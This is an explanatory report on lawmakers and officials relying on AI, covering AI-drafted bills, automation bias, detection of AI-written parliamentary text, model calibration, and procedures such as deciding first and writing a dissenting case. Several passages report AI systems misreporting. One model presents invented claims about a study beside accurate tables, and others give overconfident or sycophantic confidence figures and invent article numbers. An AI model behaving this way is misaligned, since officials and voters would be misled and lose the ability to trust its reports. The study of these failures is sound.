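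Other offices go further. An aide said his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the members' questions. The AI would have influenced whom a member heard and what she asked, even if she never saw its answers. If it had left out the only economist who had studied an earlier failure of the same policy, the committee would have made an omission error that she could hardly have noticed.

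House rules forbid staff to finalise legislation with AI or to give a chatbot information about constituents. Most staff who spoke to the newspaper did not know the rules, and nobody could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking them.

In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed a summary of an amendment to a defence bill. Its first line contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded", which apparently nobody in the office had read before filing it. The use of AI became public only because of this careless copying. Luna said that most staff use AI and that her aide had done nothing illegal. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* reports that an earlier post by Luna seemed to confirm that Claude had at least edited a bill, and that she replaced it with one saying Claude had only written a summary.

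Legislators without staff have to use AI tools themselves. South Dakota's state senators have no full-time staff, and one of them, Amber Hulse, uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation. She knows which of her documents came from a chatbot, but a member of Congress with a large office may not.

### A law written by ChatGPT in Porto Alegre

In June 2023, Ramiro Rosario, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, secretly had ChatGPT draft a bill to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously. Rosario revealed ChatGPT's role six months after submitting the bill and a week after it became law. Unbias the News calls it the world's first bill drafted entirely by AI.

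Rosario relied on the chatbot for the text of the law, but the other councillors did not know it was involved, so they cannot have deferred to it. If they deferred to anyone, it was to a colleague with a popular proposal. The account also contains no mention of a mistake in the law, so the unanimous vote is not an example of automation bias. A flawed draft would have better tested how carefully the council read the bill.

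The council failed to discover who or what had written the text, but few people would have done better. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey et al., 2026) cites research in which people who tried to recognise AI-written text were right only 50% to 55% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Disclosure could still have helped, because councillors who knew the source could have looked for typical AI errors, such as references to laws that do not exist.

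AI can also influence legislators' votes through summaries of bills. Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, told Transformer in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that she uses language models to reduce long bills to a few clear sentences for colleagues whose support she wants. If a summary left out a cost, Priestley could notice because she knows her bills, but a busy colleague who read only the summary might support the bill without learning of the cost.

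### The drafting lawyers of the US House

Lawyers in the US House of Representatives' Office of Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into legal text and can catch errors in a draft. Politico interviewed eight people who work or have worked with the office and reported in August 2026 that AI-written drafts from congressional staff and outside groups were swamping the lawyers. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) quotes one of the eight, who said that the lawyers spend longer fixing such drafts than they would writing the bills from scratch.

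Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* describes typical errors. Some drafts cite existing laws incorrectly. Others define "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, D.C., and tribal nations from a federal programme. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, says AI also misses whether money should be a tax credit, deduction or exclusion, or a grant.

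Choosing between a tax deduction and a tax credit is a policy decision. A $1,000 deduction reduces taxable income, so it saves $370 for someone whose top tax rate is 37% but only $100 for someone whose top rate is 10%. A $1,000 credit reduces the tax itself and can save both of them the full amount. If a legislator has not decided who should benefit most, a chatbot may write either version, and she and her staff may not realise that the draft contains a policy choice.

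Staff who submit a wrong citation show automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, if they could easily have looked up the law. The definition of "state" is harder to classify, because a junior aide may not know there is anything to check. Some staff may also have little faith in the AI and expect the lawyers to correct its mistakes. The student pairs in the flight task may have relied on each other in the same way, but the House's second readers are specialists.

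The lawyers evidently caught many errors, since people who know the office could describe them, but nobody has published how many they missed. Their workload gives some reason for concern. Stan cites March 2026 testimony by Warren Burke, who leads the office, that it prepared 30,494 bills in the two-year Congress that ended in January 2025, nearly three for every one that members introduced. The office has hired many more lawyers, but their average experience has fallen by 22% since the Congress of 2019–2020, and 58% have served for less than ten years. If experience protects lawyers against automation bias, as it protected radiologists, these newer lawyers will miss more errors.

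It isn't clear how much of the extra work comes from AI. According to Gizmodo, requests for legislation were 72% higher in 2025 than two years earlier, but this figure does not separate AI-written drafts from others. The claim that AI drafts take longer to fix than to write is based on what people told a reporter, not on measured working hours.

Engadget reports that staff who draft with AI no longer have to learn the issue as deeply, and NV's *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals* reports that people who bring in such drafts often struggle to explain what they want the bill to achieve. This is harder to fix than a wrong citation, because a lawyer cannot find out what a member wants by checking the draft against the law. She has to ask the aide questions such as who should receive the money, and the aide may not know.

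Older drafting methods forced staff to answer such questions early. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned staff about their policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives before he wrote anything. The House's tax committee moved away from this approach in the mid-1990s, when it began to require legal text before members discussed a proposal. Congress has also lost expertise. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980. The problem therefore predates AI, but AI makes it much easier to produce a bill before anyone has thought it through.

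The drafting office's own tool, the Comparative Print Suite, shows how a proposal would change existing law. If it cannot locate where a change belongs, it returns an error instead of a guess. This should expose a reference to a nonexistent section, but probably not a definition of "state" that leaves out tribal nations, because such a definition can be legally valid.

The Congressional Research Service, which provides Congress with nonpartisan analysis, tested AI before relying on it. According to Legis1, the service had six language models write 3,000 summaries of bills, and fewer than 3% met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. The tests took two years, so some of the models were probably much weaker than today's. A summary could also fail without containing a factual error. The service plans to spend another 12 months comparing five current tools, including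 ChatGPT and Claude.

Politico found no confirmed case of either chamber of Congress voting on a bill written entirely by AI. But Porto Alegre's councillors learned that AI had written their law only because its sponsor told them, and members of Congress could also vote on an AI-written bill without knowing it.

### Sweden's "chatbot lawmakers"

*AI arrives in Parliament* (Sandle, October 2026) discussed what "Sweden's chatbot lawmakers" could mean for Canada. The phrase appears to refer to a study that Suvanto and colleagues completed in June and Chalmers University of Technology publicised in September. The researchers found that members of the Swedish parliament were submitting a growing number of motions (written proposals) containing AI-written text.

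To build a detector, the researchers took 1,400 Swedish motions from before ChatGPT existed. They had a language model summarise each one and then write a new motion from the summary. This gave them a human and an AI version of each text. They then gave every word and pair of neighbouring words a starting weight:

weight = (uses in AI texts − uses in human texts) / (uses in AI texts + uses in human texts)

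A word that appears 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce errors. To classify a new text, the detector adds up the weights of the text's words and word pairs, plus a constant, and labels the text AI-written if the total is zero or more. The researchers built a similar detector for written statements in the British parliament.

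| | Whole text classified as AI-written | At least one paragraph classified as AI-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden, 2021–2022 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Sweden, 2025–2026 | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| United Kingdom, January to April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |

The detector's results for the earliest period are almost certainly false alarms, because hardly anyone could have used a chatbot then. They suggest that about one percentage point of the 9.4% is also false. Such errors are far too few to explain the increase. *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* (Delaryd, 2026) puts the number of AI-assisted motions in the latest session at about 300. The researchers left out motions shorter than 2,000 characters, so the share among all Swedish motions could differ.

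The detector is more reliable than looking for a single telltale phrase. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* reports 601 uses of "I rise to speak" in the British parliament in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 227 in the same period of 2023. One MP regards the phrase as a sign of ChatGPT, but many members were new after the 2024 election and may have preferred formal openings or copied one another.

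None of the Swedish or British texts disclosed the use of AI. The British results may apply more to government than to ordinary legislators, because written statements normally come from ministers.

The study examined language, so it cannot establish whether anyone deferred to AI. One member may have worked out her whole argument and then asked a chatbot to phrase it, while another may have asked a chatbot what to propose. Minerva Suvanto, who led the research, warns that AI-written text is often so well phrased and convincing that even the person submitting it may overlook errors.

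### Can a model explain a bill?

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* offers some evidence about the quality of the advice legislators might receive. It tested six models on 15 Romanian law proposals. Each model received a description of the changes and had to write the justification most likely to accompany them. Another language model then scored the result's similarity to the official justification from 1 to 5.

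The three best models, two versions of GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged just over 4.6. All six models did better on predictable bills, such as those that put European Union directives into national law, than on unusual political ones. The average was 4.53 for the easiest bills but 3.93 for one that reserved money for a particular religious institution. On the unusual bills, the models tended to invent plausible general reasons because they lacked the political background.

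The paper also warns of a "competence trap". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but 4.09 for getting the facts right. Its answers had the structure and vocabulary of an expert memo, but some contained invented article numbers or wrong dates. A legislator who judges a memo by how professional it sounds could miss these mistakes.

High scores do not mean that the models gave good advice. An official justification presents the case for a bill and may leave out its weaknesses, so a model could score 5 by repeating a bad argument. A legislator deciding how to vote also needs the case against the bill. The scoring was also lenient. The judging model never gave a score below 3, and it tended to favour longer answers. The Congressional Research Service applied its own professional standards to a different task and rejected nearly everything.

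No legislators took part in the Romanian test, and the paper leaves an experiment with legislative staff to future research. The test therefore cannot show whether a member of parliament would notice an invented article number or change her vote because of a misleading argument.

### How elected politicians respond to evidence

Experiments on how elected politicians use ordinary evidence give some indication of how they might respond to an AI's advice. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an online experiment with 232 elected local policymakers in the United States, including mayors, city councillors and school board members. The researchers chose two policies that conservatives tend to favour, including stand-your-ground laws on self-defence, and two that liberals tend to favour, including rent control. Each participant read about two of the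 four and then rated how strongly they supported each.

The researchers randomly varied whether the evidence was strong or weak. For example, the strong evidence on cash assistance came from scholarly reviews, which found no link between such programmes and people working less. The weak evidence was a local news story about one small programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence made almost no difference.

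The effect of ideology on how participants judged the evidence varied by policy. Conservatives were more likely than others to find weak evidence on rent control convincing, but this difference disappeared when the evidence was strong. On cash assistance, they were less convinced even by strong evidence. For the other two policies, ideology made little difference.

This is encouraging because it suggests that politicians can change their minds and can tell a good study from an anecdote. But the same openness could make them vulnerable to a chatbot that presents an anecdote as an established finding. The participants could see whether the evidence came from many large studies or from one small programme. They would not have this information if an AI adviser wrote only that "research shows" cash assistance does not discourage work. All of the evidence in the experiment was also real, so it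 did not test whether politicians would recognise an invented study. Finally, the participants had volunteered for a survey and did not have to defend their answers to voters.

Other experiments have found that politicians reason no better than the people they represent. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel (*Nonrepresentative Representatives*, 2018). The politicians were more inclined than citizens to continue a failing course of action they had already invested in, and to prefer whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. A politician with these habits may resist an AI that recommends abandoning her project, even when the AI is right. She may also accept its advice more readily if it describes her preferred option as current policy.

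Politicians also interpret evidence in line with their existing views. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues tested 954 Danish politicians. More evidence increased the influence of the politicians' earlier attitudes, which the researchers had expected it to reduce. This result is less hopeful than the American one, but the Danish experiment measured whether politicians interpreted information correctly, while the American one measured whether information changed their support for a policy. If the Danish result also holds for AI advice, a longer memo could give a legislator more material from which to pick support for what she already believes.

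### Party, voters and staff

A legislator's vote may not reflect her opinion of the AI's advice. If her party has decided to close rural railways, she may vote for closure even after a chatbot has convinced her that it is a mistake. She may also oppose closure regardless of the passenger forecasts because she represents a village on the line. Researchers could not tell from either vote how much she trusted the AI, so they would have to ask for her private judgment as well as record her vote.

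Party discipline can also spread an AI's influence. Where members follow their leaders, an AI that persuades the few people who set the party's position may affect a hundred votes, even if no other member has seen its advice. Many members may not know that the advice came from an AI.

Parties can limit an AI to finding ways to achieve aims they have already chosen. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, used its own AI tool for a proposal involving $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. The tool searches documents and generates text designed to comply with the Byrd rule, which requires provisions in certain budget bills to affect the budget. Bills that comply can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. Such a tool is unlikely to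 lead conservatives to raise taxes, but its assessments of which cuts comply with the rule could still influence which ones they propose.

Staff can limit an AI's influence by checking its work, but only if their office expects them to. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff must take AI training, may not use AI to produce final texts such as speeches, and face unannounced spot checks. These checks can show whether staff follow the rules, but the office would have to compare some of their memos with the sources to find out whether they also notice bad advice.

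An AI adviser probably has the most influence over details on which neither the party nor the voters have a view. A member who knows how her party wants her to vote on a housing bill is unlikely to have instructions about its definition of "state". If a chatbot wrote a definition that omitted tribal nations, her aide did not question it and the drafting lawyers missed the omission, she could vote to exclude those nations from the programme without ever considering whether they should be in it.

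## Showing officials how confident the AI is and why

A lawyer reviewing AI-written bills would catch more errors if she knew which passages were most likely to be wrong. An AI adviser could help by giving a confidence figure with each answer, but only if the figures are well calibrated, which means that of 50 recommendations given at 80% confidence, about 40 should be right.

### When an answer is worth checking

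Suppose that reviewing a recommendation takes 2 staff-days and always catches any error, while an uncaught error wastes 20 staff-days. The expected loss from skipping the review is the chance of an error multiplied by 20. At 90% confidence, that is 0.1 × 20 = 2 staff-days, which equals the time the review takes, so staff should review every recommendation with confidence below 90%.

This rule fails when the adviser is overconfident. If the adviser reports 95% confidence, the expected loss appears to be 1, so officials following the rule skip the review. But if such recommendations are right only 80% of the time, the actual expected loss is 4, twice what the review would have cost.

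The rule also changes if reviews miss errors. A review that catches half of them prevents half of the loss, so it is worth 2 staff-days only when confidence is below 80%.

Good calibration is not enough either. Suppose an adviser is right on 80 of 100 recommendations and gives each one 80% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but staff would have to review all 100, which would take 200 staff-days. Another adviser, also right on 80, gives half of its recommendations 98% confidence and the other half 62%. If those figures are accurate, staff can review only the less certain half. They would spend 100 staff-days and miss one error, which counts as another 20 staff-days, for a total of 120.

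### How well models know what they do not know

Researchers often use the Brier score to measure how accurate stated confidence is. They square the difference between each answer's stated probability and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then average the results. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day. Somebody who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than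 the guesser would have done. Within each generation, larger models were better calibrated, so a ministry that switches to a smaller model to save money may get less reliable confidence figures as well as less accurate answers.

Searching through files is closer to an official's work. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models folders of invented financial documents and asked 41 questions, three times each. The table applies the 90% review rule to two of the models, in the condition where the folders also contained irrelevant documents:

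| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with a stated confidence | 123 | 118 |
| Answers below 90%, which staff would review | 5 | 37 |
| Errors among the reviewed answers | 4 | 14 |
| Errors that would escape review | 22 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all of its answers at about 98% confidence, but only 81% of those were right. With the staff-day figures used above, following the rule would take 450 staff-days (10 for reviews and 440 for errors), while reviewing everything would take 246. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated, but following the rule would still take slightly longer than reviewing everything (254 staff-days against 236).

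These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more, but the share fell to about half in a provisional regrading. Both companies have since released newer models.

A ministry could use its own records to correct inflated confidence figures, for instance by treating a stated 98% as 81%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would then have to review almost every answer, because nearly all of them came with the same confidence.

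An AI's confidence estimates are sometimes badly wrong but still useful for ranking its answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Picking problems for their high estimates tends to pick overestimates, so the gap may be smaller on problems that somebody else chooses. Still, the model solved 24% of the problems it had rated at 75% or higher and 7% of the rest. Staff who have time to check only ten answers could therefore start with the ones the AI is least confident about, even if they don't believe the percentages.

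An adviser can also admit ignorance by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, publishes an index of factual reliability that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but scored 46 on the index, below Gemini 4 Carbon's 54. If the index is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined about 10%, so it gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right.

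*LLMs don’t know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments in which recent models underestimated their general capabilities. A model can apparently underrate its overall ability and still be too confident in a particular answer.

Part of the overconfidence comes from training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. That training made them more accurate but worse calibrated. The chatbots were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on the measure of confidence. An official could use this by pasting a chatbot's answer into a new conversation as if it were hers and asking how likely it is to be right.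 But the experiment used multiple-choice questions and fairly small models. On a policy question, a sycophantic chatbot might rate the answer higher because it seems to be hers.

Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately, but the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. The models' confidence followed their accuracy on questions similar to those in the training, but on other subjects it followed how consistent their answers were. A stated confidence of 95% on an unusual policy question may therefore mean only that the model would give the same answer if asked again.

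Asking several companies' models doesn't fully solve this, because they tend to make mistakes on the same questions. When any of the six models in Sánchez's test failed a question, at least four of them failed it 47% of the time, or 14% after the provisional regrading.

### What people do with percentages and hedges

Most chatbots do not show their confidence as a percentage, so users have to judge an answer by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. The 301 participants read answers from older models, including GPT-3.5, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

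The researchers then paired right answers with wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer in about 75% to 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. People who read the models' normal explanations managed only about 59% to 60%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that their text did not convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. An official who finds a three-page memo more convincing than a paragraph may also be mistaking length for accuracy. People told them apart better when the wording matched the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" introduced less probable answers and "I am sure" introduced more probable ones.

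Readers respond strongly to such phrases. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". The samples seem to have been small, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. Either way, it is hard to say what probability each of those two phrases should convey.

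Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges reduce over-reliance. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For some of them, half of its answers began with a hedge, which the researchers placed at random. The table shows the share of questions that participants answered correctly:

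| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| AI with hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" | 89% | 40% |
| AI with hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…" | 90% | 48% |

The hedges were random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have helped by making people more careful in general, and hedging the answers most likely to be wrong might help more. But even with the better wording, people who saw a wrong answer did much worse than people without AI, probably because the AI's answer replaced their own research. People without AI searched the internet for 93% of the questions, while people who saw the AI's answers without hedges did so for 19%.

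The personal hedges also made participants less willing to use the system. A ministry might accept less use, but a company that sells chatbots has a reason not to. Officials who see "I'm not sure" on every answer may also stop noticing it.

Numbers and charts can help too. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which showing an AI's numerical confidence improved people's performance, and a 2023 study in which a chart of the uncertainty in house valuations made people slow down and think analytically. They also warn that people, including experts, often misread numerical probabilities. A precise figure can also do harm if it is wrong. A display of "98%" beside each of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers would have given officials a reason to skip the checks they needed.

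### When explanations help

It seems natural to ask an AI adviser for its reasons as well as its confidence. Yet reasons can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI that was right half of the time. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as the AI:

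| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less curious. When the AI was right, 71% of those who saw only its answer wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation. Showing sources without explanations worked better, because it raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. People opened the sources only about a quarter of the time, so making them easier to use might help further.

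Citations that supported the AI's mistakes led doctors to give up correct answers. The pages linked here, however, were mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could find that it contradicted the AI.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance if they make checking the answer easier than working it out alone. One of the wrong explanations in the experiment claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. A rough division shows that the share is about half. People did better when a wrong explanation contradicted itself in this way.

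In a table of passengers by month, an official would see four months with no passengers and ask why. A general argument about declining demand for rural railways would give her nothing comparable to check. Short reasons about escape routes had no significant effect on Dutch police officers' trust, perhaps because the officers could not easily verify them either.

An AI's reasoning can be wrong even when the figures it cites are accurate. Sánchez describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 presented correct tables from the study's results alongside three invented claims about how the study worked, with no obvious change in tone. This is a single case, but it shows why staff should trace every important statement, not only the numbers, to a document.

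If a ministry has another AI do this checking, that AI can also defer too much. Liu and Gao asked language models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis tool. When a note falsely listed a safety check as present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. The models questioned false alarms far more often than false reassurance. Telling them to be careful did not reliably help. Having a model verify each note in a separate step recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model and less for another.

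### Separating forecasts from value judgments

A confidence figure has a clear meaning only if someone could later find out whether the statement was true. If an AI recommends closing a railway line with "80% confidence", the figure could mean the chance that closure saves money or the chance that most experts would agree, and no future event could show that the recommendation was right. The chatbot that gave opposite answers to two German politicians' offices, both at "Medium confidence", attached the label to this kind of judgment.

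A briefing can avoid this by giving confidence only for forecasts and leaving the value judgment to the minister. For the railway line, it might look like this:

| Statement | Confidence | How to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the line stays open, it will carry at least 100,000 passengers next year | 70% | Ticket sales |
| If it closes, the ministry will save at least 3 million a year | 85% | The ministry's accounts |
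| If it closes, at least 200 residents will lose their only practical way to get to work | 60% | A survey of residents |
| The saving is worth the loss of access to work | None | The minister decides |

The AI can still help with the last row by working out what the choice implies. If closure saves 3 million a year and 200 residents lose their means of getting to work, the ministry saves 15,000 a year for each of them. The minister has to decide whether their access is worth more than that. If only 100 residents would lose it, the figure doubles to 30,000, so her staff have good reason to check the number of residents carefully.

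Such a briefing would also let the ministry build up a record of the adviser's calibration, though slowly. If the line closes, nobody can score the passenger forecast. Even a perfectly calibrated adviser could easily get anywhere from 35 to 45 forecasts right by chance out of 50 given at 80%. But 50 forecasts are enough to reveal an adviser that gives 95% and is right only 80% of the time. It would get about 40 right instead of the expected 47 or 48, a shortfall that would almost never happen by chance if the adviser were well calibrated. Forecasts for the next few months would produce a record soonest, although an adviser that predicts next quarter's ticket sales well may be poor at predicting the next ten years.

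Values also affect which forecasts appear in the briefing. The table above covers passengers, savings and journeys to work, but not elderly residents who use the train twice a year to see their families. An AI adviser that chooses what to forecast could therefore bias the decision even if every percentage is accurate. The minister's staff can reduce this risk by listing the consequences that matter to her before asking the AI for forecasts.

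## Deciding first and requiring a dissenting case

Officials can overlook a confidence figure or leave a source unopened. Without new software, a ministry can change the order of work so that they have to think about the question before acting on the AI's answer. Under a decide-first procedure, officials record their own judgment before they see the AI's. A ministry can also refuse to sign off a recommendation until someone has written a case against it.

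### Recording a judgment before reading the AI's

For the railway line, a minister's office could run the decide-first procedure like this:

1. Staff write the question in neutral words and collect the evidence, including the memo about the repairs.
2. The minister reads the evidence and writes down her choice, her confidence in it, the facts it rests on and what would change her mind.
3. An official puts the question and the evidence to the AI adviser, but leaves out the minister's note.
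4. The minister compares the AI's answer with her note. If she changes her mind, she writes down which fact or argument persuaded her.

The note should include her confidence because advice can make people more confident without changing their choice. *More Isn't Always Better*, a 2026 experiment on advice from several AIs, recorded participants' confidence in both their first and final predictions for each case.

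In some public bodies, officials see the AI's assessment before making their own. In Catalonia, software called RisCanvi estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and officials then confirm or modify its assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagree with the software only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The agreement rate alone does not prove bias, but officials who only press a button to confirm an assessment leave no record of what they would have decided themselves.

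### What deciding first achieves

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online participants to improve pictured meals by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions, because they force people to think before they accept an answer. The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the AI was wrong:

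| | Followed the AI's mistake | Chose the right ingredient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw the AI's suggestion at once | 64% | 8% |
| Used one of the three forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| Had no AI | not applicable | 49% |

The forcing designs cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Over all questions, including those where the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% without them. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

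Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to handle wrong advice best with the systems they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy demanding mental work seemed to benefit most. When the AI was wrong, the share who got the whole replacement right rose from 2% to 11% in this group. Among the other participants it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. A minister who dislikes working through details may therefore gain less from the procedure than her analysts.

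Later experiments had mixed results. Agudo and colleagues had 150 people in Spain judge three mock criminal cases. In one case, the AI's assessment conflicted with the witnesses' accounts. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or modify it, their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than the 34% for people who had confirmed or modified it at the start.

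Few participants adopted the AI's mistake outright. Based on the published figures, 67 of the 150 retreated to a "medium" probability of guilt. A minister could similarly postpone a decision even though she already had enough evidence to make it. Asking her to say what changed her mind might prevent this, but the experiment did not test that.

Experts may also lose something by deciding first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven could see from the start which findings an AI had flagged, and eight saw the flags only after they had recorded a provisional diagnosis. The table gives their accuracy on the findings where experts were expected to agree most:

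| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw the AI's flags from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Decided first | 94% | 66% |

These gaps are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, deciding first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. A ministry with a very accurate adviser could therefore make more mistakes by deciding first, although it might still benefit if the errors it caught were the most serious ones.

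The radiologists who decided first changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. A minister may be even more reluctant to change her mind if she fears that a written record of it could leak.

In the trial with 70 clinicians, some saw a language model's opinion before deciding and others decided first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the trial report, gives average scores of 85% for those who saw the AI's opinion first and 82% for those who decided first, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher.

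Deciding first also seems to have influenced the AI. Clinicians in that group pasted their own answers into the chat, although the model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of a clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had answered first. The model was a version of GPT-4, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Still, a minister's office can easily avoid the problem by keeping her note out of the chat.

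Neither trial clearly showed that deciding first took longer. The radiologists who decided first took no longer, and the clinicians took about a minute more per case, which could be due to chance. After Everett and colleagues excluded people who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to a minute and a half and became statistically significant. A minister would probably need much longer, because she would have to read evidence she might otherwise have skipped. The radiologists rated the AI less useful when they had to decide first, but nearly all the clinicians enjoyed using it in either order.

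The method sometimes fails. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that an AI's recommendations caused in psychiatric assessments of violence risk. Some doctors decide first without being required to. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, a German trainee said of language models, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." But the participants in Agudo's experiment might also have expected to resist wrong advice before they saw it.

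*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes the more basic criticism that forcing designs still centre on the machine's recommendation, because their explanations cover only that option. An official could instead ask the AI for the evidence for and against each option, without a recommendation. She would then have no answer she might copy, but the AI would still influence which evidence she sees.

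### Requiring a case against the recommendation

The second procedure starts once the minister has the AI's recommendation and is inclined to accept it:

1. Her office looks for someone who really doubts the recommendation. If nobody does, it chooses a specialist who had no part in preparing it.
2. That person receives the original evidence as well as the AI's answer.
3. She writes up to two pages on the assumption most likely to be wrong, the evidence against it and what would follow if it failed. She also states whether she believes the objection herself.
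4. Someone checks any disputed fact that the office can settle in the time available.
5. The minister answers the main objection in writing before she signs. She may reject it, but must give a reason.

The critical assumption about the railway line is that passenger numbers fell because fewer people wanted to travel. The memo about the repairs would overturn that assumption.

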